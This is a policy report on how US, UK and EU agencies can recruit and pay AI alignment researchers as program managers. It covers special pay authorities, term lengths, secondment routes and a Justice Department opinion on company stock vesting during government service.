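DARPA can appoint a limited number of scientists and engineers without following the normal civil service hiring rules. Most of them have the same basic pay ceiling as other senior scientists, but DARPA can add payments until their total pay reaches the Vice President's official salary. For up to five posts that the director designates, the ceiling is 150% of Level I of the Executive Schedule. OPM lists Level I at $253,100, so the limit is $379,650, which is enough to match the hypothetical candidate's $350,000 salary. Only DARPA and a few other defense bodies have this authority, so the NSF and CAISI can't use it.

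Those agencies can ask for critical position pay instead. The agency head has to show that the post needs an extremely high level of expertise, that it is critical to an important part of the agency's mission, and that the extra pay is necessary to recruit or keep an exceptionally well-qualified person. OPM can allow at most 800 such posts across the government at any one time. An alignment program manager with a large budget could plausibly qualify, but the agency would have to persuade two other offices that alignment research is critical to its mission, which is partly a political judgment.

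A recruitment incentive is easier to arrange than critical position pay because the agency can normally approve it without going to OPM. If the candidate earns the ordinary maximum salary of $197,200, the agency could pay her up to $98,600 more for agreeing to stay two years. Paid in two equal parts, one each year, this would bring her yearly total to $246,500, which is close to critical position pay and just under the $253,100 limit on the combined pay of most federal employees.

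ARIA has the most freedom over pay because Parliament made it a separate body whose staff are not civil servants, and ARIA sets their pay within its budget. It could in principle pay a programme director as much as a company pays a researcher, though the money would come out of its funds for research and running costs. Like the others, it cannot offer shares.

Critical position pay at Level I would give the candidate $106,200 more over two years than the $200,000 offer. If she resigns from her company, this reduces her loss by 7%, from $1.5 million to about $1.39 million. If she takes leave and her stock keeps vesting, it reduces her loss by more than a third, from $300,000 to about $194,000. Even a DARPA post that matched her salary would leave her $1.2 million short if she had to resign. A special pay authority is therefore most useful for a candidate who can keep her stock, or who never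 had much, such as a university researcher.

The start date can be worth as much as a special pay rate. Suppose the candidate's stock vests in portions of $100,000 every three months. By starting three months later, she keeps one more portion, nearly as much as critical position pay would add in two years. The agency should ask about her vesting dates before it starts a long argument with OPM. (If the argument takes three months, she will get the $100,000 anyway.)

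### Whether mission makes up for pay

Many people study alignment because they worry about what powerful AI could do, but this motive may not make up for a public employer's lower pay, because the companies appeal to it too. The AI Security Institute offers candidates direct influence on how governments and companies handle AI, access to several companies' models before release, and freedom from product pressure. Anthropic tells applicants for its alignment posts that they will work on the risks from powerful future systems, and OpenAI describes its alignment work as helping AI benefit all of humanity. A researcher who believes these companies can expect to do important work there and receive stock as well.

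Some officials worry about the opposite problem, that high pay would attract people who care more about money than about the work. Ernesto Dal Bó, Frederico Finan and Martín Rossi tested this in Mexico (*Strengthening State Capabilities*, 2013). In 2011, a federal program was recruiting about 350 community development agents for 167 poor municipalities. Recruitment sites chosen at random advertised a monthly wage of 5,000 pesos, a third more than the 3,750 pesos advertised at the rest. Applicants then took intelligence and personality tests and answered questions about their motivation for public service.

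The higher wage attracted applicants with higher IQ scores who were no less motivated by public service than the applicants at the low-wage sites. People were also more likely to accept a job at the higher wage. Dal Bó, Finan and Rossi estimate that the elasticity of labor supply is about 2, so a 10% higher wage makes roughly 20% more people willing to take the job.

Raising pay from $197,200 to $253,100 would be a 28% increase, close to the wage difference in the Mexican experiment. An agency can't expect the same response, because the higher Mexican wage compared well with other local jobs, while $253,100 is still far below what a frontier AI company pays. The finding that higher pay did not attract less public-spirited applicants probably carries over better. Applicants had a reason to exaggerate their public spirit, but it applied at both wages. So an agency need not hold pay down to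 keep its staff public-spirited. The experiment did not test whether a strong mission can make up for low pay, since everyone was applying for the same kind of job.

Scott Stern's *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004) surveyed biologists who were finishing postdoctoral posts, many of whom had several job offers. Stern compared offers made to the same person because the best scientists tend to get both more money and more freedom, so comparing different people would hide any trade-off between the two. Offers from employers that let scientists publish their research paid roughly 25% less than other offers to the same scientist.

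That large discount covers only part of the gap. A 25% cut would leave the hypothetical candidate with a salary of $262,500, but the government is offering about $200,000, 43% less than her current salary. If the $400,000 of stock that vests each year counts as pay, the offer is 73% less. Stern's sample was also small and came from another field, and some of his scientists may have accepted lower pay because publications would help them earn more later.

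Freedom to publish also helps recruitment only where the agency offers it. The AISI advertisement says the team intends to publish its research, but a halt to CAISSI's publications removes that attraction there. Companies can also let researchers publish. Anthropic lists work on research papers among the tasks for its alignment researchers, although a company can still withhold results that would help a competitor.

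AISI is the best real example of a government competing for these people. It opened in 2023 and, according to Transformer, had about 250 staff by August 2025, around 90 of them technical. Geoffrey Irving came from DeepMind, and Jade Leung came from OpenAI and later became the prime minister's AI adviser. They and others gave up company pay for a government salary, so the mission clearly attracts some very good people.

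AISI may not have been able to hire them on ordinary civil service pay. It nearly doubled the base salary at the top level, which suggests it did not think the mission was enough. Transformer gives other reasons AISI hired faster than the EU AI Office. AISI can hire people of nearly any nationality for many technical jobs, while the AI Office requires EU citizenship, and AISI started with £100 million, more than twice the AI Office's €46.5 million. AISI's chair, Ian Hogarth, credits its freedom from much of the usual bureaucracy. Each of these advantages would help AISI hire even candidates who cared only about money.

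A list of successful hires also leaves out everyone who declined. Senior people who join may have already sold enough stock that another year of company pay matters little to them, while a younger researcher with a family and no savings may see the same offer differently. The hypothetical candidate, with $2 million of vested stock, is closer to the senior people.

Jacob Coxon's resignation shows that conviction can lead someone to give up stock in a frontier AI company. Coxon, a researcher, left Anthropic in September 2026 because he feared that AI could kill everyone. He told Axios, in *Scoop*, that he had worked there for four months and would have received his first stock after six. However, he still had stock in OpenAI, his previous employer. He had also lost faith in Anthropic, and leaving a company for that reason is a different decision from leaving one that he still thought was doing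 good work.

Turnover would be a better test of the mission argument than hiring, because people may accept low pay for a year and then change their minds. There seem to be no public figures for how many technical staff AISI loses each year or where they go. AISI has grown from about 90 technical staff in August 2025 to more than 100, but that could mean ten arrivals and no departures, or forty arrivals and thirty departures. AISI could provide much of the missing evidence by publishing how many candidates refuse its offers, how long its researchers stay at each pay level, and how many leave for AI companies.

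## Choosing the length of the appointment

The agency recruiting the hypothetical candidate has offered her two years, but US rules would let it offer at least four. She may find a shorter appointment easier to accept because she can return to research sooner, but somebody else will then have to look after most of what she starts.

### The terms on offer

A US term appointment is a government job that ends on a fixed date unless the agency renews it. The regulation in eCFR's *Temporary and Term Employment* allows terms of more than one year and up to four. An agency that appoints someone for less than four years can extend the job up to that limit and, according to FindLaw's *Purpose and duration*, should mention this option in the advertisement. The Office of Personnel Management can approve a longer term if the agency justifies it.

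The Department of the Interior's *Ten Year Term Appointing Authority for STEM Positions* explains that term appointments to some jobs in science, technology, engineering and mathematics can last up to ten years. OPM wanted to give agencies an alternative to contractors for long projects, since technical staff often work project by project and move between employers. An alignment program might well qualify, because project work and uncertain future funding are both accepted reasons for a term appointment.

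A term appointment can be less secure than its length suggests. At the General Services Administration (GSA), which manages federal buildings, the first year is a trial period in which the agency can dismiss the employee at any time, according to its *Temporary and Term Employment and Appointments*.

DARPA has its own hiring law for up to 140 posts, in the U.S. Code's *Personnel management authority to attract experts in science, engineering*. It can extend an employee's service beyond the basic limit if this would make the agency more efficient, but program managers rarely stay for the maximum. Around 2008, DARPA told applicants to expect four to six years. According to DARPA's *Program Managers*, program managers now typically serve less than five.

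The European Commission hires temporary agents to fill vacant posts, and contract agents to add capacity where it has too few officials. The temporary-agent terms below come from the Commission's *Make a difference* (2025), which advertised a team leader job at the AI Office. The contract-agent terms come from its *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026).

| Appointment | First term | Extension | Usual maximum |
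|---|---|---|---|
| DARPA, special hiring law | Up to 4 years | Up to 2 years | 6 years |
| ARIA programme director | Typically 3 years | Up to 2 years | 5 years |
| US term appointment | More than 1 year, up to 4 | Up to the four-year limit | 4 years |
| US term appointment, some technical jobs | More than 1 year, up to 10 | Up to the ten-year limit | 10 years |
| EU temporary agent | 1 to 3 years | Once, up to 2 years | 5 years |
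| EU contract agent at the AI Office | 1 year | Repeated extensions possible | 6 years |

### The case for short terms

DARPA (2016) says the short tenure and constant rotation of its managers are probably the most important reason it has kept innovating. It prints each manager's leaving date on their ID badge, and one office director estimated that about a quarter of the staff leave every year. A manager who knows she has four years has a reason to start building early and to stop projects that aren't making progress.

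Rotation also brings in people who know the current state of the field. Dalrymple came to think that part of his plan for Safeguarded AI had gone out of date in less than two years. A researcher who left a frontier AI company two years ago no longer knows first-hand how it trains its models.

Long service can make people cautious. Stefanie Tompkins, who ran one of DARPA's offices, said that people who stay in one place tend to refine what they are doing instead of starting over. A new manager's reputation doesn't depend on the projects she inherits, so she may find it easier to cut them.

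DARPA even sees an advantage in forgetting past disappointments. Armed forces had long tried to hide aircraft from radar, and an official who remembered the disappointing results might have refused to fund another attempt. New radar-absorbing materials and computer-controlled flight then made stealth aircraft possible. An alignment method that failed on a weak model may likewise deserve another try on a stronger one, although a manager could judge this better with a written record of why it failed the first time.

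A fixed term also limits the damage from a hiring mistake. Tompkins said that about 30% of DARPA's new hires turn out to be "amazing", but nobody can know in advance which ones. Interviews and ranking exercises are weak tests of research judgment, so an agency could treat the first term as the test and renew only the managers who do well.

All of this testimony comes from people who chose to work at DARPA. The agency does not seem to have compared short terms with long ones. Its managers also have large budgets and unusual freedom, which may explain as much of its record as the short terms do.

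### What DARPA lost through turnover

*Transitioning DARPA Technology* (Richardson 2001), a study funded by DARPA, concluded that high turnover among program managers made it harder to get new technology into military use. Companies in one large 1990s program complained that a replacement manager cared more about his own new program than about finishing the one he had inherited. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, had earlier found that a program's objectives also tend to shift when its manager changes.

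Turnover and poor record-keeping had also left DARPA unsure of what it had achieved. Richardson traced 18 programs that began in 1991 and found that 12 had led to products in military systems. The same team had earlier used documents, interviews and DARPA's records to list the decade's successes, but that list included only about half of those 12. If an agency does not know which projects succeeded, it cannot tell which of its managers had good judgment.

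Richardson also describes a successful program that nearly disappeared. DARPA had developed SPEAKeasy, a radio that used software to do the work of several separate radios. It performed very well in an Army exercise in April 1996, but about six months later a new DARPA director ended the research and withdrew the last 30 months of funding. The Army and the Air Force were reluctant to take it over. Then the program manager happened to mention SPEAKeasy to a Pentagon official at a retirement ceremony. The official set up a working group, which led to a radio program for all the armed forces. If the manager had already left DARPA, there might have been nobody to tell the official about it.

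The same study gives some reason not to overstate the harm from turnover. Two-thirds of the 1991 programs reached military systems, while data from private industry suggested that 18% to 25% would be normal. Half of the programs were of types especially likely to find a user, but 56% of the other half also reached military systems. Richardson did not systematically study failed programs across DARPA's history, so the study cannot show how many would have survived with a longer-serving manager.

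Later evidence suggests that continuity still depended heavily on individuals. GAO, Congress's audit office, found in 2015 that DARPA left program managers to find users for their technology but gave them little training in doing so. DARPA's regular program reviews did not consistently check the managers' plans for finding users. DARPA's *Our Research* warns in an archive of old programs that the people who ran them may no longer be available to answer questions. An alignment program would have the same problem if it produced a good method for testing models and nobody remained to persuade AI companies to use it.

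DARPA can preserve some continuity by following a promising program with another on the same technology. *The DARPA Model for Transformative Technologies*, a book about the agency, calls these "multigenerational programs". Support contractors also stay when managers leave, and some learn a great deal about the work.

A short-term manager also has to look for her next job while she is still awarding funding. On a two-year term, the search would probably begin just as her first projects do. If she hopes to join a company or university that she funds, she may be slow to cancel its project, regardless of the rules on jobs after government. Nobody seems to have measured how often this affects funding decisions.

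### What fits into a term

Suppose the candidate spends nine months designing a program and another nine running calls for proposals, choosing projects and signing the awards. The projects then run for three years. All these lengths are assumptions.

| Length of her term | Months left to steer projects | Share of the projects' three years |
|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 6 | 17% |
| 36 months | 18 | 50% |
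| 48 months | 30 | 83% |
| 60 months | 36, with 6 to spare | 100% |

A program manager on a two-year term would see some early results but leave before she could tell a slow project from a failed one. She would use the judgment she was hired for mostly to choose projects, and hardly ever to decide which ones to stop.

A third year would cost her little more if she resigns from her company, because she forfeits the $1.2 million of unvested stock however long she stays in government. Under the assumed salaries, her total loss would rise 10%, from $1.5 million to $1.65 million, and her time with the projects would triple. These figures leave out any new stock the company would have given her. If she takes leave and her stock keeps vesting, the loss rises by half, from $300,000 to $450,000, and the company may not want to hold her job open for three years.

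Recruitment adds more time. ARIA planned to open applications in August 2026 for programme directors who would start in May 2027, about nine months later. DARPA can move much faster. In *The DARPA Model for Transformative Technologies*, a former program manager recalls intensive vetting and then starting work three weeks after meeting the director. Security clearance, the background check for access to secret material, can add to the wait, although a manager who funds only open research may not need it. We assume nine months for recruitment and another three for clearance.

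A delay before the candidate's first day holds up the program but does not shorten her term. If she starts work but cannot begin the design until her clearance arrives, a two-year term leaves only three months for steering the projects. The program loses more if the agency waits until she leaves to look for a successor, because the projects then have no program manager for 12 months, a third of their planned life.

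| Arrangement, starting from a two-year term | Months she steers | Months without a program manager |
|---|---|---|
| Recruitment starts when she leaves | 6 | 12 |
| Successor starts three months before she leaves | 6 | 0 |
| Permanent deputy covers until the successor arrives | 6 | 12, with the deputy in charge |
| One-year renewal, then recruitment | 18 | 12 |
| Two-year renewal, then no successor | 30 | 6, after which the projects end |

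The overlap costs about $50,000 in extra salary, which is very little for a year of supervision. However, the agency would have to start recruiting a replacement in month nine, when the candidate had only just finished designing the program. Few agencies are likely to start that early unless the program's plan requires it.

Renewing a program manager's appointment gives her the most time with her projects, but the agency has to decide with little evidence. If she is going to leave after two years, the agency needs to start searching for her successor by month 12, six months before the first awards. An agency could reduce this problem by offering three years initially and renewing only if her early projects look promising.

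A permanent deputy protects the program even if the manager leaves suddenly, and can also shorten the manager's start-up period. If the deputy saves three months by preparing the contract templates and eligibility rules before the manager arrives, a two-year term leaves nine months for steering projects instead of six. But the deputy needs enough technical knowledge and authority to stop a failing project. Otherwise, failing projects will continue until a successor arrives.

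Richardson recommended matching a manager's term to the expected length of the projects. On this calendar, the term would be four and a half years, which DARPA and ARIA can both offer with an extension. An ordinary US term appointment is six months too short, so the agency would need OPM's approval or one of the longer terms available for technical positions.

Richardson also wanted DARPA to improve its handovers and to give new managers a reason to treat inherited programs as their own. DARPA could leave part of the budget uncommitted so that the new manager can fund projects of her own. Each manager could also write down why she rejected or stopped particular projects, since a program's published results rarely explain that.

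### How Safeguarded AI changed directors

ARIA's Safeguarded AI program depended heavily on Dalrymple at first, because he had spent five years developing the idea behind it. He told ARIA (2024) that he wanted to give AI the kind of safety assurance that people expect from nuclear power and passenger aviation. Yoshua Bengio joined as scientific director in August 2024 (ARIA, 2024), but Dalrymple continued to lead the program.

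Most changes to the plan began before Dalrymple left. He cancelled the machine learning competition, and ARIA then dropped a planned second call for applications in physical systems such as supply chains, apparently also before he left. The program was meant to show a safer way of using powerful AI than giving people general access to a chatbot. This aim assumed that companies might keep the riskiest models from the public, and ARIA concluded that the assumption had failed.

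The existing application projects could run to their scheduled end, and ARIA said it might extend a few. One team had interviewed more than 80 people in the medicine supply business and built mathematical models of it. Teams like this lost the larger funding call that was supposed to come next. The money for applications now goes to cybersecurity, where ARIA is spending £22 million on eight projects, including work on containing AI agents and on protecting code in Android devices.

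This history is hard to reconcile with DARPA's argument that new managers are the ones who cut old work. Dalrymple cancelled an important part of his own plan after more than two years in the job. His approaching departure may have made that easier, but he attributed the decision to the pace of AI progress.

Ammann took over in spring 2026, after Dalrymple had led the program for almost three years. According to her programme page, she had effectively been running it alongside him. She also took part in the conversation that led to the cancelled competition. Dalrymple became technical adviser, and the contracts, funding and goals for the mathematical tools stayed the same. Agustín Martínez Suñé, a computer scientist from Oxford, now holds Ammann's former post of science and technology lead.

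This resembles the permanent-deputy arrangement, except that the deputy was promoted. ARIA chose the person who needed the least time to learn the program, although it plays down the value of continuity and presents the change as a source of fresh leadership. The choice was probably sensible, because Ammann had only about a year and a half before the program was due to end, and nine months of recruitment could have taken up half of that time.

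ARIA says that Dalrymple decided to change roles but gives no reason, so it is unclear whether his term was ending anyway or whether he could have had the two-year extension. The length of Ammann's appointment does not appear to be public. Nearly everything known about the handover comes from ARIA, and the teams that lost the second call may see it differently.

### Temporary contracts at the EU AI Office

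The EU AI Office has to enforce the AI Act for as long as the law exists, so its work has no natural end date. Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* that the office employed more than 140 people in 2026, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit. Most of the unit's staff have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity.

The European Commission expects to have about 40 openings for contract agents at the Office during 2027. If it fills them all and nobody leaves, the staff will grow by more than a quarter. The openings still depend on the EU's 2027 budget and its long-term budget for 2028 to 2034, and the Commission reserves the right to postpone or stop the recruitment.

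The contracts are formally for "auxiliary tasks", but technology specialists may test general-purpose models for serious risks, investigate possible breaches of the law and deal with the companies directly. The Commission wants people with experience in subjects including alignment, interpretability and attacks on AI systems. The call also covers lawyers, operations staff and paralegals, so not all 40 openings are for researchers.

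Temporary contracts let the European Commission add specialists without waiting for its permanent staff to acquire the skills. They also let it change its mix of specialists as AI changes, since an expert in today's attacks may not be the person it needs in 2032. But a one-year first contract is a weak offer to someone with a permanent job. All new Commission staff serve nine months of probation, which could take up three-quarters of that contract.

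The six-year limit causes more trouble later. If 40 contract agents start in 2027 and all stay as long as possible, their contracts will all end in 2033. Even if the start dates were spread evenly, the Office would have to replace almost seven of the 40 every year, not counting resignations. When an investigator leaves, the Office may lose the only person who remembers what a company promised when it released a model, while the company can keep the same lawyers on the case for as long as it likes.

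The Office could avoid some of this by staggering start dates and pairing each contract agent with a permanent official on long investigations. It could also make posts that require long experience with particular companies permanent, and keep temporary contracts for specialties that change quickly.

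## Borrowing staff from universities, charities and companies

Under the assumed figures, the hypothetical candidate loses about $1.5 million if she resigns from her company for the two-year post, but only about $300,000 if she goes on leave and her stock keeps vesting. An agency therefore has good reason to consider borrowing her instead of hiring her. The usual arrangement is a secondment, in which a person works temporarily for government while remaining employed by another organization.

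Borrowed staff have ties to two organizations, so the agency needs to know who employs them, who pays them, how long they can stay and which decisions they may make. The answers differ a good deal between the main routes.

| Route | Employer | Who pays | Length | Decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intergovernmental Personnel Act, on detail | Home university, charity or public body | Home employer; the agency may repay all, some or none | Up to 2 years, plus 2 more | May lead projects, but not appraise, discipline or reward staff |
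| Same Act, by appointment | Federal agency, temporarily | Agency, at federal rates | Up to 2 years, plus 2 more | Same limits |
| NSF rotator | Home institution | Home institution; NSF repays most of it | Usually 1 to 2 years, at most 4 | Runs reviews and recommends awards |
| Guest researcher at NIST | Normally the home institution | Normally the home institution | Set by agreement | Research, with officials deciding for the agency |
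| Privately funded fellowship | Usually a charity or host nonprofit | Donors | Usually 1 to 2 years | Depends on the legal route into the agency |
| UK inward secondment | Home employer | Home employer, often repaid by the department | Commonly up to 2 years | Set by agreement |
| EU seconded national expert | Home employer, usually a public administration | Home employer pays the salary, the Commission pays allowances | Up to 2 years at first, normally 4 at most | Assists officials, and may not hold a management post |
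| US Tech Force manager on leave | Federal agency, with the company keeping her on its books | Agency pays the salary; company stock may keep vesting | 1 to 2 years | Technical projects, not purchasing |

### The Intergovernmental Personnel Act

Congress passed the Intergovernmental Personnel Act in 1970 to let skilled people move between the federal government and other public bodies. Under eCFR's *Temporary Assignments Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA)*, a federal agency can borrow staff from state, local and tribal governments, universities, federally funded research centers and some nonprofits. Under the U.S. Code, a nonprofit qualifies only if one of its principal functions is to offer advice, research, education or similar services to governments or to universities concerned with public management. An alignment charity might have to show that it meets this test, since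 its research may serve AI companies and other scientists more than governments. The borrowing agency decides whether a nonprofit qualifies, and other agencies can rely on that decision.

Companies do not qualify because Congress wrote the Act for cooperation among public and nonprofit bodies, and a business fits none of the Act's categories. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, whose charter commits it to a public purpose, but it is still a for-profit company. The candidate could not avoid the rule by taking a university job for a few weeks. She would need at least 90 days in a career position there, and she would already have resigned from her company and forfeited her stock.

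(A separate law from 2002 covers loans of company employees to agencies, which U.S. Code's *5 U.S.C. § 3701 (Definitions)* calls "details". Congress set a time limit on that program that appears to have run out, so an agency would need legal advice before relying on it.)

For people who qualify, OPM's *Intergovernment Personnel Act* describes two arrangements. On a detail, the person remains employed by her home organization and normally stays on its payroll. On an appointment, she becomes a temporary federal employee with federal pay. The two organizations negotiate who pays, and OPM advises that the one that benefits more should usually pay the larger share.

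Someone on a detail can also earn more than the federal salary limit. NSF converts academic salaries to a 12-month rate, according to its *Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA) Assignments*, so a professor who earns $180,000 for a nine-month academic year would receive $240,000. The limit for ordinary federal posts is $197,200. GAO found that people on these assignments accounted for about 12% of NSF's workforce from 2008 to 2017 but 17% of its staff costs. They therefore cost about 50% more per person than NSF's other staff, although the other staff include many in junior and administrative jobs.

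The Act is a good way to hire an alignment professor because the agency can pay her what she already earns. But her university salary is unlikely to match what a frontier AI company would pay her, so the Act is a poor way to compete with those companies on pay.

The agency or the home employer can end an assignment at any time, ideally with 30 days' notice, and it ends automatically if the home employer stops employing the person. A university that wanted its professor back could therefore leave a program without a manager. After four continuous years on assignment, borrowed staff must return to their home employer for at least 12 months before starting another. OPM tells agencies not to offer them permanent jobs, because the Act is not meant to help people change careers.

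### What NSF's rotators may decide

NSF calls its borrowed scientists rotators. As program directors, they organize review panels, talk to potential applicants, recommend which proposals to fund and may help define new funding opportunities, according to NSF's *Rotator Program*. Much of an alignment program manager's work would be the same. NSF (2022) says it uses rotators partly because they bring fresh perspectives and are close to the frontier of research, and it hopes they will take knowledge back to their universities.

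Those universities apply to NSF for money, so NSF restricts rotators' own proposals. While at NSF, a rotator may submit a proposal to the agency only to continue or extend work that it already funds. She can submit new proposals the day after she leaves, but for a year somebody else must negotiate with NSF on her behalf. NSF also lets rotators spend approved time on their own research, which should appeal to alignment researchers who worry about falling behind.

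In July 2022 OPM clarified that borrowed staff may assign work to federal employees and set milestones, but may not write their annual appraisals, discipline them or reward them. NSF kept using rotators as managers. In October 2024 they held 27 of its 279 supervisory posts, including six of the eight assistant director posts and half of the 36 division director posts, according to the NSF Office of Inspector General's *Review of NSF's Use of Non-Federal Employees in Supervisory Positions* (2025). About half of NSF's workforce had a rotator in their management chain. OPM had told NSF in September 2024 to stop using rotators as supervisors, but over the next three months NSF advertised two more supervisory jobs open to them.

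*NSF Elevates Career Staff to Lead Directorates* (Zhang, 2026) reports that NSF has since moved rotators out of supervision and put career staff in charge of its directorates. According to an internal memo, NSF also planned to cut the number of rotators from nearly 400 to about 70. It did not renew some temporary staff whose skills it judged a poor match for the administration's priorities. An alignment researcher could still be a rotator in principle, but she would compete for far fewer places, and NSF's leaders would have to want expertise in her subject.

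The limit on supervision matters less for an alignment program than it did for NSF's directorates, because a program manager needs to choose research but doesn't need to write staff appraisals. An agency could put a borrowed professor in charge of the technical program and have a permanent deputy manage the staff. The deputy would also remain after the professor returned to their university.

### Guest researchers, fellows and European secondments

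The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is the parent agency of the US government's AI testing center, which changed its name from CAISI to CAISSI in 2026. NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* (2025) mentions guest researcher arrangements alongside ordinary federal jobs, but gives no terms for pay, length or authority. Guest researchers normally work in NIST's laboratories while remaining employed by their own institutions. This suits the center's testing work, where an outsider can build a test or try to break a model's safeguards while officials decide what to do about the results. It is a poor fit for choosing grants, because a guest researcher could not do that work without making the decisions herself.

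In a privately funded fellowship, a charity pays a specialist to spend a year or two in government, sometimes through a nonprofit that qualifies under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, for example, has placed AI specialists in agencies and congressional offices with money from Open Philanthropy, a large American foundation. These fellowships let agencies with no spare salary budget bring in experts for free, and give young researchers a way into government. But the fellow's pay depends on a donor who may care a great deal about what the agency decides.

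British departments can borrow people from companies as well as universities and charities. The person stays on their home employer's contract and payroll, and the employer and the department agree how much the department will repay. If an AI company went on paying the candidate's $350,000 salary and her stock kept vesting, she would lose nothing under the assumed figures. But the company would then be paying the person who decides which alignment research gets public funding. That might be tolerable for a technical adviser on a narrow project, but it would be very hard to defend for someone running a program like AISI's Alignment Project.

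The European Commission's seconded national experts come mainly from national governments and other public bodies, though some can come from universities and nonprofit research institutes. The EU AI Office could use this route to borrow a specialist from a national cybersecurity agency, but it would not help the Office borrow the candidate. Seconded experts also cannot hold management posts, so even an eligible expert could not head a unit.

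### Tech Force and the ban on outside pay

Company employees can now work in US federal agencies while on leave from their jobs. In December 2025 OPM launched Tech Force, a program to place about 1,000 technologists in agencies for two-year terms. The agencies employ them directly and pay salaries of $150,000 to $200,000, according to Defense One's *After shedding thousands of feds, Trump admin's new 'Tech Force'*. Most are early-career engineers and data scientists. OPM also wants more than 100 experienced managers on leave from partner companies, which include OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palantir, according to Nextgov/FCW's *DOJ clears the way for government to hire technologists*.

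Tech Force exists to modernize government computer systems and help agencies use AI, not to fund alignment research, but its managers had the same problem as the hypothetical candidate. They held unvested company stock, and a criminal law seemed to forbid them from receiving it while they worked for the government.

Section 209 of title 18 of the U.S. Code bars an executive branch employee from receiving salary, or an addition to salary, from a source other than the United States as compensation for her government service. Both the employee and whoever pays her can face a fine and prison. A company that innocently let an employee's stock vest while she worked for the government would have had some reason to worry.

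OPM asked the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (OLC), which gives legal advice to the executive branch, whether the stock could keep vesting. OLC answered in *Application of 18 U.S.C. § 209 to Continued Receipt* (March 3, 2026) that this is generally lawful.

OPM supplied a hypothetical case for the opinion. An employee of a large, publicly traded technology company receives restricted stock units from it in December 2024, before anyone discusses government work. The company has many kinds of customers, including the agency he later joins. The units vest quarterly over three years, and the only condition is that he remains an employee. In January 2026 he takes unpaid leave to start a 12-month job at the agency. The company nominated him for Tech Force but did not steer him toward that agency. He works on separate technology projects at grade GS-14, one grade below the top of the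 ordinary pay scale, and makes no policy.

Nobody disputed that the stock was valuable and came from outside government. The question was whether it was pay for government service, which requires "an intentional, direct link" between the payment and the government job. OLC looks for the link with six factors:

1. **Dealings between the agency and the company.** A contract is not a concern if it is a small part of the business of both.
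2. **The employee's power to help the company.** A post without policymaking, plus recusal from matters that affect the company, largely removes this concern.
3. **What the company says it is paying for.** A statement that it does not intend to pay for government service is enough, and so is silence. OLC treats this as a low bar.
4. **Signs of another motive for the payment.** The stock rewards past work and encourages the employee to stay with the company, and it would keep vesting on any other kind of leave.
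5. **Whether people outside government get the same benefit.** The best evidence is that the company has also given leave for other kinds of work. Medical and parental leave count for less, because employers often have to grant them.
6. **Whether the payment depends on government service.** The company had fixed the amounts and dates before the employee's government job came up.

The company does not need a special policy on leave for public service if its general policy covers outside work. If it does have a special policy, employees who take leave for government work must not get better terms than those who take leave for comparable jobs. OPM's example included up to 13 months of company health insurance, and OLC warned that this could be a problem if employees on leave for other jobs did not get it.

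The weakest part of the argument is probably the claim that the employee has already "earned" the stock. He would lose it if he resigned, so he has not earned it the way he has earned last month's salary. While he is in government, the company gives him more shares every quarter, though all of his work is for the government. OLC compares this with a 1976 decision on White House Fellows, who spend a year in government. That decision let a Fellow's company count the year toward his seniority, which could bring longer vacations later, but said the company should not normally pay him for vacation time he built up during the year. OLC concedes that stock is "a closer question" than seniority. Its best reply is that he would also receive the shares if he spent the year on leave for an unrelated reason, which makes it hard to call them payment for government work.

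The opinion also builds on a 2022 decision that let Stanford University faculty keep their discounted mortgages while on leave to work in government. OLC had reasoned that Stanford chose whether to grant leave, and that the mortgage benefit then followed automatically. The new opinion applies the same reasoning to stock, even though stock is much easier to turn into cash.

Although the conclusion can apply outside Tech Force to people in similar circumstances, it has some important limits:

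- OPM told OLC to assume that employees would stay out of every matter affecting their companies. OLC did not examine whether they could.
- OLC did not consider start-ups or the unusual pay packages of senior executives. It had in mind employees who were young, fairly inexperienced and on standard pay.
- New stock awards during government service could break the law in some circumstances.
- OLC would not say how it would treat a discretionary stock award made shortly after a nomination, and had a similar worry about one made shortly before. It advised companies to nominate people only after making any discretionary awards.

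The opinion therefore approves a general plan, but not each person in it. OPM's director, Scott Kupor, calls the opinion binding on the executive branch in *Pounding the Rock at OPM* (2026). The opinion does not bind the courts, and a later administration could withdraw it.

### The candidate as a program manager on leave

Suppose the candidate takes leave from her frontier AI company to run an alignment funding program for a federal agency. Neither OLC nor a court appears to have ruled on a case like hers, so the analysis below is not settled law.

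Some of the six factors would be little problem for her. The company can state in writing that it is not paying her for government work. If it awarded her unvested stock (assumed to be worth $1.2 million) on its normal schedule, before anyone mentioned a government job, the amounts and dates are unrelated to her new post.

The company's record on leave is less certain. A young company that has grown quickly may never have let a researcher spend two years at a university or charity while her stock kept vesting. If it has granted long leave only to new parents and government recruits, that would count against it, although OLC says this would not settle the question. The agency should ask for examples early. A policy the company wrote last month and has never used is some evidence, but weaker than a record of three researchers taking leave to teach.

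Her stock may also be less standard than in OPM's example, since AI companies sometimes make special awards like OpenAI's one-off bonuses. If her company gave her a special award in March and nominated her in April, she could not safely rely on the opinion. She would also have to be careful about the new stock her colleagues receive each year. If her company is still private, her units may vest only after a sale or a stock market listing, whereas the employee in the example only had to stay employed.

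The hardest factor is how much the candidate could help her employer. While the employee in the example might repair a tax agency's software, she would decide which parts of AI safety deserve public money, and her company competes in that field.

Suppose a program manager on loan from an AI company has $10 million and two good proposals. One would build independent tests that might expose faults in every leading AI model, including her employer's. The other would develop a training method that her employer could adopt for free. Neither proposal comes from her company, so a rule against handling its applications would not apply. Yet the decision might matter more to the company than any grant it could win. She could recuse herself, but if she did so in every similar case, she would have little left to do.

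The agency's dealings with the company also become harder. OLC gave such dealings little weight because the employee in the example could do little for his company. A program manager can do more, and some agencies deal with AI companies constantly. Leading AI companies voluntarily give the government's AI testing center access to their models, so one company's cooperation could matter a lot to the center. NSF spends about $9 billion a year, mostly at universities, so no AI company is likely to matter as much to NSF. The candidate would be safer on this factor at NSF than at the testing center.

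The amounts would make her arrangement harder to defend in public. Under the assumed figures, $800,000 of company stock would vest during her two years in government, twice the $400,000 that the agency would pay her. None of the six factors depends on that ratio, but OLC says the law is meant to stop officials from serving "two masters", and most of her income would come from the company.

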